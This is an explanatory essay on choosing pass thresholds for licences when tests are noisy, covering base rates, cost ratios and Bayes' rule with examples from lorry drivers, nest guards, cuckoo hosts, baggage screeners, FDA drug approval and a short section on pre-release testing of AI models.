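# Setting Pass Thresholds for Licensing Decisions When Evaluations Are Noisy

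## What does a licensing authority decide when its tests make mistakes?

A licensing authority decides whether people or firms may do something that could hurt others, such as driving a heavy lorry or selling a medicine. It relies on tests, which sometimes pass applicants who should have failed and fail applicants who should have passed. The authority still has to set a minimum score for granting a licence. Statisticians, engineers and biologists have studied that choice, mostly without licences in mind. A government or developer faces the same choice when it uses tests to decide whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model.

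Suppose an authority that licenses lorry drivers gives each applicant a simulator test and sees only the score, out of 100. An applicant is acceptable if the authority would license them knowing everything about their driving, and unacceptable otherwise. Skill comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide where acceptable driving begins before any test can help. The authority cannot observe whether an applicant is acceptable, at least until they have spent some years on the road. The score is only evidence, since a good driver can have a bad morning and a poor one can get an easy route.

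The authority grants a licence to any applicant who scores at or above the pass threshold. At any threshold, it can make a false approval, which licenses an unacceptable applicant, or a false refusal, which turns away an acceptable one. The expected number of each mistake depends partly on the base rate, π, which is the share of all applicants who are unacceptable.

### Moving the threshold and improving the test

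Suppose that 1,000 drivers apply and that the base rate is 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every unacceptable driver have a true skill of 40 points and every acceptable driver a true skill of 60. The test adds noise in the shape of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of a driver's scores would land within 10 points of the true skill. The distance between the two averages, in units of the test's noise, is the separation. Here it is 20 divided by 10, or 2. With the pass threshold at 50, the authority can expect these results:

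| | Licensed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable drivers | 16 (false approvals) | 84 | 100 |
| Acceptable drivers | 757 | 143 (false refusals) | 900 |
| Total | 773 | 227 | 1,000 |

The test correctly classifies 84% of acceptable drivers and 84% of unacceptable ones. But most of the applicants who fail, 143 out of 227, would have driven acceptably, because acceptable applicants are nine times as common as unacceptable ones.

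The authority can raise the threshold to reduce the 16 false approvals or lower it to reduce the 143 false refusals. The first three rows below use the same simulator. In the last row, each driver takes the test four times and the authority averages the scores. If the errors in the four scores are independent, averaging halves the noise and so doubles the separation to 4.

| Test | Pass threshold | False approvals | False refusals |
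|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| One sitting | 50 | 16 | 143 |
| One sitting | 60 | 2 | 450 |
| Average of four sittings | 50 | 2 | 20 |

When each driver takes the test once, changing the pass threshold to reduce one type of error increases the other. Reducing false approvals to 2 means refusing half of the acceptable drivers. The better test also reduces false approvals to 2, but with only 20 false refusals.

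A change of threshold can easily be mistaken for a change in the quality of the test. An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they saw earlier. The first correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. For the second, the figures are 98% and 50%. The separation is 2 for both, and they differ only in how familiar a face must feel before they claim to know it. But the first seems to have the better memory, because averaged over old and new faces, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%.

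Percentage correct is a poor guide for a licensing authority too. At a threshold of 50, the single simulator test gives the right decision on 841 drivers out of 1,000, while licensing everybody without a test would be right on 900. The same encyclopedia article warns against trying a test on only one kind of case, because someone who claims to recognise every face will score 100% if they have seen all the faces before. Similarly, an authority that checks its simulator only on known bad drivers learns how often they fail, but not how many good drivers would fail too.

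### Weighing one error against the other

The best threshold depends on more than the error counts, because a false approval and a false refusal do different amounts of harm. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* (MaBouDi, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from foraging: an animal that wrongly rejects food misses a meal, while one that wrongly accepts it may swallow poison. The cost ratio, L, is the harm of one false approval divided by the harm of one false refusal.

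With the same simulator and a single test, the best of the three thresholds depends on how bad a false approval is compared with a false refusal. If the two are equally bad (L = 1), a threshold of 40 is best, with a total harm equal to 70 false refusals, against 159 at a threshold of 50. If a false approval is five times as bad, 50 is best, at 223 against 270 for 40 and 460 for 60. If it is fifty times as bad, 60 is best, even though it turns away 450 people who would have driven acceptably.

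The right threshold also depends on whose harm goes into the ratio. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* (Turner, Spike and Magrath, 2023) models animals that listen to the alarm calls of another species. A vulnerable caller should call on slight evidence, because a missed predator harms it far more than a needless flight. For a hardier listener, the same calls include too many false alarms, so it gains less from heeding them. A regulator worried about crashes and a haulage firm short of drivers could disagree about a pass threshold for the same reason, even if both read the test correctly.

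### From a score to a probability

The error rates above run from the kind of driver to the score: of the acceptable drivers, how many reach 50? The authority has the opposite problem, because it holds the score and wants to know the kind of driver. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter, describes the test's probabilities as "in a sense, backwards" from the decision-maker's side. Bayes' rule turns them round, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

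$$\frac{P(\text{acceptable}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{unacceptable})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds, before the test, that a driver is acceptable. With 900 acceptable drivers and 100 unacceptable ones, these odds are 9 to 1. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is for an acceptable driver than for an unacceptable one. About 84% of acceptable drivers and 16% of unacceptable drivers reach a score of 50, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is about 5.3. Multiplying 9 by 5.3 gives odds of about 48 to 1 that a driver who passed is acceptable. The counts in the first table, 757 to 16, give the same odds apart from rounding. For a driver who failed, the likelihood ratio is about 0.19 and the odds are about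 1.7 to 1, so the driver is still more likely to be acceptable than not.

An exact score gives more information than a pass or fail. Under the bell curves assumed here, a score of 60 is 7.4 times more probable from an acceptable driver, and a score of 40 is 7.4 times more probable from an unacceptable one. If a driver scores 40, the average for unacceptable drivers, the odds that the driver is acceptable fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, so the driver is still slightly more likely than not to be acceptable. This conclusion depends on the base rate. If half of all applicants were unacceptable, the same score would leave odds of 7.4 to 1 that the driver is unacceptable.

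Base rates and the consequences of errors can be reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence before stopping a suitcase, but missing one could be a disaster, which is a reason to stop suitcases on weak evidence. Landy also cites research suggesting that people are bad at choosing a threshold when one of the two kinds of case is much rarer than the other. An authority therefore has reason to work out its threshold explicitly rather than leave it to an examiner's intuition.

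### Where the problem was worked out

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the mathematics its modern form. They did not claim that a test could establish whether a particular hypothesis was true. They looked for what they called a "rule of behaviour", which someone could apply again and again without being wrong too often in the long run. As Amstat News recounts, they named the two possible mistakes errors of the first and second kind: rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. (Which licensing error counts as the first kind depends on which hypothesis the tester starts from, so the plain names are safer.)

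The paper's central result is that, among all rules that keep the rate of the first error within a fixed limit, the one that makes the second error least often sorts cases by their likelihood ratio. In one of the paper's examples, an investigator has five measurements with a known average and wants to detect whether their true spread is larger than supposed, while raising no more than one false alarm in a hundred. If the true spread is double the supposed value, the best rule misses the difference 42% of the time. A rule based on the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known average, misses it 49% of the time. Better use of existing data can therefore reduce one error without increasing the other, just as extra sittings can.

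Neyman and Pearson wrote that the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator", and they offered no formula for it. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner, and noted that the answer depends on such things as whether the punishment is death or a fine.

Researchers studied this problem in the 1950s through signal detection theory, which concerns how to decide whether a noisy observation contains a signal. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the theory began with the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who must decide whether a fluctuating voltage is pure noise or noise plus a signal. They found that a receiver that computes the likelihood ratio is best under each of the various definitions of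 "best" then in use. The observer must still choose an operating level, the equivalent of a pass threshold, and they listed prior probabilities and the relative importance of errors among the considerations that should guide this choice. Tanner and Swets (1954) reported two experiments on human vision in which people tended towards the behaviour the theory recommends, and the share of signals they detected depended on the share of false alarms they gave.

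Biologists have studied the same problem in animals that must decide whom to let in. In 1989 H. Kern Reeve published a set of models that cover, among other cases, a nest guard that meets both nest-mates and strangers whose smells or markings overlap. The best acceptance threshold in these models depends on how often the guard meets each kind and how much harm each mistake does, which correspond to the base rate and the cost ratio in licensing. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve and found 45 that had derived a hypothesis from the models. Results agreed with the prediction in 79.5% of these, agreed partly in 11.4% and disagreed in 9.1%. Honeybees, for instance, admit both nest-mates and strangers more readily when nectar is plentiful and robbery does the colony less harm, as expected if they lower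 their threshold.

This is decent support, though Reeve co-wrote the review, which counts papers without formally pooling their data. In one of the failures, paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp should have become stricter towards intruders, but they made more errors of both kinds. Moving a threshold cannot increase both kinds of error if the separation stays the same. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with its hosts' ability to tell friend from stranger.

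### Testing an AI model before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has run several of these and describes its evaluations as attempts to measure capabilities that may pose risks. In the terms used so far, the model is the applicant, and the authority is whoever can block its release, which may be the developer itself. A model is unacceptable if releasing it on the proposed terms would do more harm than the authority is prepared to allow.

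Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities differs from testing lorry drivers in three ways. First, a high score counts against the applicant, so the scale has to be flipped before "at or above the threshold" means a pass. Second, the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look harmless every time, so averaging four repeats of the test would not remove the error. Third, Neyman and Pearson's rules limit how often an authority errs over a long run of decisions. A thousand lorry drivers may apply within a year, but an AI authority may see only a few models, so it could take a long time to make enough decisions for that guarantee to hold.

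In debates about AI, "threshold" can also mean a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require extra safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through a serious cyberattack. A capability threshold concerns what the model can actually do, while a pass threshold is the evidence the authority requires before it will grant a licence. A model well above a capability threshold may therefore still deserve a licence because its safeguards held up under testing, and a model below the threshold may be refused one because the tests were too weak to rule out the danger.

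## How should the pass threshold move when the share of unacceptable applicants changes?

The pass threshold should rise when the share of unacceptable applicants rises and fall when it falls. The evidence about an applicant includes both the score and the pool the applicant comes from, so if the pool gets worse, an applicant needs a better score for the authority to be equally confident that the applicant is acceptable. The size of the adjustment depends on the noise in the test and can be very large when the test is noisy.

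### From two harms to a rule

Count harm in units of one false refusal, so that a false approval does harm L. Suppose the authority has seen an applicant's score and puts the probability that this applicant is unacceptable at p. Licensing does harm only if the applicant is unacceptable, so its expected harm is L × p. Refusing does harm only if the applicant is acceptable, so its expected harm is 1 − p. Licensing is at least as good as refusing when

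$$L\,p\le 1-p,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{1-p}{p}\ge L.$$

So the odds that the applicant is acceptable must be at least L to 1. If L is 10, the authority should license anyone whose probability of being unacceptable is at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. This standard does not depend on the share of unacceptable applicants in the pool.

The base rate matters when the authority works out which scores meet the standard. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the odds before it, (1 − π)/π, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the product has to be at least L, the authority should approve when

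$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{acceptable})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{unacceptable})}\;\ge\;L\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With L = 10 and a base rate of 50%, a result must be ten times as probable from an acceptable applicant as from an unacceptable one to justify a license. At a base rate of 10%, the required ratio falls to 1.1. At 1% it is 0.1, so the authority should license an applicant even when the result is fairly strong evidence that the applicant is unacceptable.

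To turn this ratio into a score, suppose as before that scores follow two bell curves with the same noise σ. Unacceptable applicants average m₀ and acceptable ones average m₁. Dividing one curve by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a score x:

$$\exp\left[\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{m_0+m_1}{2}\right)\right]$$

The curves have the same height halfway between the two averages, where the ratio is 1, and every extra point multiplies the ratio by the same factor. Setting this expression equal to L × π/(1 − π) and taking logarithms gives the pass threshold:

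$$x^*=\frac{m_0+m_1}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{m_1-m_0}\,\ln\left[L\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right]$$

The threshold is the midpoint plus the second term, which can be positive or negative. The second term is zero when licensing everyone would do the same expected harm as refusing everyone.

### One test and three pools of applicants

Take the lorry simulator again, but rescale it so that unacceptable drivers average 0, acceptable drivers average 2 and the noise is 1. (On the original scale these were 40, 60 and 10 points.) Let a false approval be ten times as bad as a false refusal. The formula then gives a different threshold for each base rate:

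| Base rate | Pass threshold | On the 100-point scale | Unacceptable drivers who get a licence | Acceptable drivers who do not | Share of licensees who are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.15 | 38.5 | 56% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 50.5 | 15% | 17% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 2.15 | 61.5 | 1.6% | 56% | 3.5% |

The threshold in the top row lets through more than half of the unacceptable drivers, but only 10 of every 1,000 applicants are unacceptable. For every 1,000 applicants, the authority therefore makes about 6 false approvals and 16 false refusals, a total harm equivalent to 72 false refusals. If it had kept the threshold at 1.05, it would have made only 1 or 2 false approvals but 170 false refusals, and the total harm would have been 185. Licensing everybody without a test would cause a harm of 100, so a threshold that is too strict for the pool can be worse than no test.

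Suppose the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, perhaps because a good training school has closed, and the authority leaves its threshold at 1.05. About 15% of its licensees will be unacceptable, and the total harm per 1,000 applicants will be 817. Adjusting the threshold would have reduced these figures to 3.5% and 359. The test still stops 85% of unacceptable drivers and passes 83% of acceptable ones, as it did before, so an authority that checked only these error rates would not notice the problem.

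Even when the authority moves its threshold correctly, the share of unacceptable licensees rises from 0.6% to 3.5%. The rule keeps the chance of being unacceptable at 9% for a driver who only just passes, but it does not fix the average risk among everyone who passes. Suppose the authority had promised the public that no more than 1.9% of licensees would be unacceptable. At a base rate of 50%, it would need a threshold of about 2.5 and would refuse 70% of acceptable drivers. That threshold is justified only if a false approval is about 21 times as bad as a false refusal, rather than 10 times. Keeping a fixed promise about the average licensee therefore changes the weight given to false approvals relative to false refusals, even though nobody has decided to change it.

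These examples assume that the authority knows the base rate, but it often does not. They also assume that the threshold does not affect who applies. In the model in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), however, a stricter standard keeps makers of less effective products from applying.

### Why a noisier test needs bigger adjustments

The second term of the formula contains σ², so doubling the noise makes the adjustment four times as large. Keep the averages at 0 and 2 but let the noise be 2 instead of 1, which cuts the separation from 2 to 1:

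| Base rate | Pass threshold | On the 100-point scale | Unacceptable drivers who get a licence | Acceptable drivers who do not | Share of licensees who are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3.6 | 4 | 96% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 52 | 27% | 35% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 96 | 0.3% | 96% | 6.6% |

Between the best pool and the worst, the threshold moves by 23 points out of 100 with the original simulator and by 92 with the noisier one. Each extra point on a noisy test is weaker evidence, so it takes more points to make up for the same change in the pool. Leaving the threshold unchanged also does more harm when the test is noisier. If the share of unacceptable applicants rises from 10% to 50% and the authority keeps the threshold at 1.2, 29% of its licensees will be unacceptable.

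Less noise has the opposite effect. If the authority averages four independent sittings of the original simulator, the separation is 4 and the three thresholds are 0.71, 1.01 and 1.29. If the base rate then rose from 10% to 50% and the authority didn't notice, about 2% of its licensees would be unacceptable. A better test makes a mistake about the base rate much less harmful, which is a reason to spend money on one even if nobody doubts the current threshold.

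### When quality comes in degrees

Drivers' skill varies continuously rather than falling into two kinds. Suppose that applicants' true skill follows a bell curve with mean μ and spread τ, and let c be the skill at which a licence does as much good as harm. If the net benefit of licensing someone is proportional to their skill minus c, the authority needs only its best estimate of each applicant's skill, and should license anyone whose estimated skill is at least c.

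The best estimate is not the score. An applicant with a very high score has probably had some luck, and an applicant with a very low one has probably had a bad day. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the score x and the pool's mean:

$$\text{estimated skill}=\frac{\tau^2x+\sigma^2\mu}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

The noisier the test, the closer the estimate lies to the mean of the pool. Requiring the estimate to be at least c and solving for x gives the threshold:

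$$x^*=c+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,(c-\mu)$$

If the average applicant is better than the required standard, the threshold is below c. If the average applicant is worse, it is above c. On the 100-point scale, let the required skill be 50 and let skill have a spread of 10 points:

| Mean skill of applicants | Applicants below the required skill | Threshold, one sitting (noise 10) | Threshold, average of four sittings (noise 5) |
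|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 40 | 47.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 84% | 60 | 52.5 |

A rule like this can look unfair. Suppose pupils of the Northern driving school average 60 and pupils of the Southern school average 40. After one sitting, a Northern pupil who scores 45 has an estimated skill of 52.5 and gets a licence. A Southern pupil who scores 55 has an estimated skill of 47.5 and does not. Both decisions follow from the evidence, but the Southern pupil could reasonably complain of being penalised for other people's driving. An authority may therefore prefer a single threshold for everybody, though this will do more total harm than necessary. Better testing would reduce the conflict between fairness and preventing harm, since with four sittings the two thresholds are only 5 points apart.

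The formula above assumes that a one-point shortfall does as much harm as a one-point surplus does good. If all that matters is which side of c an applicant's skill falls on, and a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the authority needs odds of 10 to 1 that the skill is above c before it approves. This adds a fixed margin for the harms and the noise to the adjustment for who is applying. The margin is 1.34 × σ√(σ² + τ²)/τ, where 1.34 is the point on a standard bell curve with ten elevenths of the area below it. For one sitting the margin is about 19 points, so the thresholds become 59, 69 and 79.

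### Do animals shift their thresholds?

Reeve's model of the nest guard leads to the same rule, with strangers as the unacceptable applicants. The guard compares each visitor's smell or markings with a remembered template and admits the visitor if the difference is small enough. If strangers become more common, the guard should become stricter, even though it will turn away more of its nest-mates.

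The hypotheses that Scharf and colleagues counted concerned costs as well as how often strangers arrive, so reed warblers provide more direct evidence. These birds can throw out a cuckoo's egg when they find one in the nest. *Rapid decline of host defences in response to reduced cuckoo parasitism* (Brooke, Davies and Noble, 1998) reports on warblers at Wicken Fen in England, where cuckoos laid in 26% of the nests in 1985 but in no more than 6% by the mid-1990s. Over roughly the same period, the share of nests at which warblers rejected a model egg that looked unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. The change seemed too fast for genetic evolution alone, so individual birds were probably adjusting to the risk. A bird that rejects eggs readily will sometimes throw out its own, so it makes sense to reject less readily when cuckoos are scarce.

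However, the threshold need not keep rising with the share of unacceptable applicants, because a higher share can also change how much harm each kind of error does. In the alarm-call model of Turner and colleagues, an animal usually has more reason to flee at another species' call when there are more predators. But when predators are everywhere, an animal that fled at every call would never eat, so ignoring the calls can be the better strategy in the model. Something similar could happen in licensing. If half of all lorry drivers were unacceptable, the threshold of 2.15 would turn away 56% of the good ones, and shops might run short of food. Each further false refusal would then do more harm than it did when drivers were plentiful. If this cut the cost ratio from 10 to about 1.1, the best threshold would fall to 1.05, the same as when only 10% of drivers were unacceptable.

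The size of the shift also depends on whether the evidence falls into distinct types. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied small Zambian warblers that host another parasite, the cuckoo finch. The researchers replaced one egg in each nest with one from another nest of the same species to see whether the owner would reject it. In one species, the zitting cisticola, eggs come in distinct types, such as blue or white with small speckles or large blotches. These birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed in type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that matched. They threw out one of their own eggs in only one of 90 trials.

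Zitting cisticola eggs come in distinct types, whereas tawny-flanked prinia eggs vary continuously, and prinias made more errors. Using a statistical model of each species' decisions, Dixit and colleagues estimated that prinias would accept 35% of real cuckoo finch eggs and zitting cisticolas 15%. Zitting cisticolas also had the lowest estimated rate of rejecting their own eggs, at 11%. When eggs come in distinct types, few or none fall in the gap between one type and the next, so a threshold anywhere in the gap leads to nearly the same decisions. The base rate could change a good deal before it was worth moving the threshold out of the gap. A licensing test that sorts applicants into clearly different groups would have the same advantage, whereas the formula for two overlapping bell curves requires adjusting the threshold every time the base rate changes.

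### Inspectors who rarely find anything

People shift their thresholds too, often without meaning to. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

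A missed tool corresponds to a false approval, and the formula also recommends a threshold with a higher miss rate when targets are rare. In the example with separation 2, the share of unacceptable drivers who pass at the recommended threshold rises from 1.6% at a base rate of 50% to 56% at a base rate of 1%. If a volunteer thinks a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, it is sensible for them to demand stronger evidence of a tool when tools are rare, so the higher miss rate alone does not show that anyone has made a mistake.

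An inspector makes a mistake by considering how rare unacceptable applicants are but not how much harm passing one would do. In Landy's baggage-screening example, suppose that one suitcase in a million contains a bomb and that missing it is ten million times as bad as opening a harmless suitcase. Then L × π/(1 − π) is 10, the same as when half of the applicants are unacceptable and L is 10. The screener should therefore require evidence as strong to clear a suitcase as the authority would require to pass an applicant from that pool. Years of harmless suitcases will tend to make the screener more lenient, but they don't justify leniency if the threshold already accounts for how rare bombs are.

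A high miss rate could also mean that inspectors are looking less carefully. Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers gave up on a picture sooner when tools were rare. That could reduce the separation itself, and no cost ratio would justify it if looking longer took little effort. False alarms help distinguish the two explanations. If inspectors have only moved their threshold, false alarms should fall as misses rise. In a larger set of experiments, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues concluded that a moved threshold could explain the effect without any loss of ability. Several attempts to get people to choose a better threshold failed. A short spell of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people kept to a better threshold when targets became rare again. An authority whose examiners seldom meet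 an unacceptable applicant could try the same remedy.

### What the rule would mean for new medicines

Drug regulators use unusually well-defined tests, so their pass thresholds can be calculated with real numbers. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did this for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* They started from the conventional significance level of 2.5%, the probability that a drug with no effect will pass a trial by luck. A higher significance level therefore means a lower pass threshold.

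The working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) sets out the calculation. Half of the patients in a trial receive the drug, and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has side effects and no benefit, or improves the outcome by one eighth of the standard deviation between patients. The paper treats these two possibilities as equally likely, so the base rate is 50%.

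Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the harm of approving a useless drug by the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States, which they put at 0.07 per patient on a scale where death is 1. They measured the harm of refusing an effective drug by the severity of the disease, which is the number of deaths plus the years people live with disability, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died of it. The cost ratio L is therefore 0.07 divided by the severity.

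They then chose both the threshold and the size of the trial to minimise the expected harm. Larger trials reduce both kinds of error, but they also expose more patients to a drug that may be useless and delay one that may work. These are some of their results, with L added:

| Disease | Severity | Cost ratio, L | Best significance level | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
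| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 0.26 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 0.33 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best significance level was above the conventional 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases in the paper and below it for the other five. The published version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the first is still above 2.5% and the second still below it.

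These differences come from the severity of the disease, because the base rate is 50% throughout. Montazerhodjat and Lo chose that figure as a neutral starting point and did not estimate it from past trials. They also tried a more optimistic assumption, that 60% of new drugs for pancreatic cancer work. This raises the best significance level from 27.9% to 51.2%, which means approving about half of the drugs that do not work. Most of that increase comes from using a smaller trial. When a drug is more likely to work, it is better to test fewer patients and finish sooner, and by the paper's formulas the best size falls to roughly 700 patients per arm. If the trial stayed at 1,027 patients per arm, the best significance level would be only about 33%.

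The same calculation can also show what share of drugs would have to be ineffective for the conventional 2.5% threshold to be right. With the paper's harms and trial sizes, 2.5% would be right for pancreatic cancer if 98% of the drugs reaching this stage did not work, and for prostate cancer if only 22% did not. So a regulator could defend 2.5% for either disease, but would need very different beliefs about how many of the drugs work.

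The estimates of harm are more doubtful. The paper counts the whole severity of a disease as the harm of refusing an effective drug, although a drug that shifts the outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation would probably leave most of the suffering in place. If such a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, L would be about 1 instead of 0.1. With the same trial and a base rate of 50%, the best significance level would then be about 8%. This is still above 2.5%, but the case for a much laxer standard is far weaker. The paper's more robust result is that one significance level cannot suit both a disease that kills most patients and one that most patients survive.

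### The FDA's move towards one trial

In practice the FDA has often required more than a single trial at 2.5%. Regulators long read the law as requiring two adequate and well-controlled trials (Mondaq, *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*, 2026). In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence. Prasad, then a senior FDA official, and Makary, then its commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that this would become the normal requirement. Confirmatory evidence could include research on how the drug works, results from similar drugs or data from ordinary medical practice. The agency could still ask for a second trial, such as when the drug's mechanism was vague or the first trial had flaws.

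Prasad and Makary calculate that a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They accept that this difference was a strong reason to require two trials when developers tested inert substances. But they argue that drug discovery has become more precise, so companies now know much more about a drug before they test it in patients. In effect, they are saying that the share of ineffective drugs among those tested has fallen, so the threshold can fall too.

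They do not estimate how far it has fallen, which greatly affects how much assurance one trial gives. Suppose each trial gives an effective drug a 90% chance of passing. If half of the drugs that companies test are useless, then 2.7% of the drugs that pass one trial will be useless, against 0.08% of those that pass two. If 90% are useless, the figures are 20% and 0.7%. For one trial to give the same assurance as two did when 90% were useless, the share of useless drugs would have to fall to 20%. If it stayed at 90%, the confirmatory evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 36, the same as a second successful trial. Good evidence about a drug's mechanism might sometimes be that strong, but the FDA would have to judge this case by case.

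Requiring two trials also means refusing more effective drugs, because each drug has to succeed twice. If an effective drug has a 90% chance of success in each trial, a regulator that requires both would refuse 19% of effective drugs instead of 10%. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and a second trial may take years. They also point out that repeating a badly designed trial does not fix its design. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, for instance, their errors are not independent and the figure of 6 in 10,000 does not apply.

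The change may be smaller than it sounds. Prasad and Makary themselves say that most cancer approvals already relied on single trials. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a drug developer who has worked on cancer since the 1990s called the policy "more of a talking point" and said she had not run two trials for an approval in that time.

It is also unclear whether the default is official policy. Prasad left the FDA at the end of April 2026, and Makary left in May. On June 25 the agency published a revised draft of its guidance on evidence of effectiveness. According to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft was open for public comment until September 22, and it gives more detail on when one trial with confirmatory evidence may be enough but does not explicitly make one trial the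 default. It will probably leave reviewers a lot of discretion.

In July, acting FDA commissioner Kyle Diamantas wrote to a member of Congress that two other journal articles by Makary and Prasad were not FDA policy (BioSpace, *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking*). The letter did not settle the status of the one-trial article, but it suggests that a journal article alone is a weak basis for a new standard. Diamantas has since resigned, and Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported on December 1 in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner would replace him.

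In January 2026, the FDA issued separate draft guidance that could make the base rate a more explicit part of these decisions. The guidance covers how companies may use Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a trial meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. Such an analysis starts with a stated probability that the drug works and updates it with the trial's results. A company and a reviewer who disagreed about how promising the drug was before the trial could then argue about that probability directly.

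## When can a test result not change the decision?

A test result cannot change a licensing decision if the authority would decide the same way after a pass as after a fail. This happens when unacceptable applicants are so rare that even a failed applicant deserves a licence. It also happens when they are so common, or do so much harm, that a pass gives too little assurance. A pass-or-fail test is therefore useful only when the proportion of unacceptable applicants lies between two limits.

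### Finding the two limits

Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of acceptable applicants and 90% of unacceptable ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The authority should license an applicant when the likelihood ratio of the result is at least L × π/(1 − π). Each limit is the base rate at which one of the two results only just meets this requirement:

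$$\text{after a fail: }\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{1}{9L}\qquad\qquad\text{after a pass: }\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{9}{L}$$

If L is 10, the first equation gives odds of 1 to 90, or a base rate of about 1.1%. Below that, the authority should license even the applicants who fail. The second gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or about 47%, and above that the authority should refuse even the applicants who pass. The limits for other cost ratios are:

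| Cost ratio, L | License even after a fail if the base rate is below | Refuse even after a pass if the base rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.011% | 0.89% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an applicant is acceptable by 9, however much harm a false approval would do. But the odds the authority needs to grant a licence rise with L. If L is 1,000, it needs odds of 1,000 to 1, so the odds before the test must be at least 111 to 1. In that case, a pass can justify a licence only if more than 99% of all applicants are acceptable.

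The authority can raise the upper limit more by failing more unacceptable applicants than by passing more acceptable ones. If the test passed every acceptable applicant instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio of a pass would rise only from 9 to 10. Halving the share of unacceptable applicants who pass, from 10% to 5%, would raise it from 9 to 18. With L at 1,000 and a base rate of 10%, a pass must have a likelihood ratio of at least 111 to change the decision, so no more than 0.9% of unacceptable applicants could pass even if every acceptable one did.

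A test with a numerical score has no sharp limits, because the authority can always require a higher score. In practice, though, the authority may still refuse almost everyone. For the lorry simulator with a separation of 2, a base rate of 50% and an L of 1,000, the best threshold is 4.45 on the scale where acceptable drivers average 2. Only 0.7% of acceptable drivers would reach that threshold. The authority would also be relying on the bell curve far out in its tail, where there are hardly any scores to check the curve against.

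Testing also takes time and money, which narrows the range in which it is worthwhile. If testing one applicant did a twentieth as much harm as a false refusal, the range at L = 10 would shrink from between 1.1% and 47% to between 1.6% and 45%.
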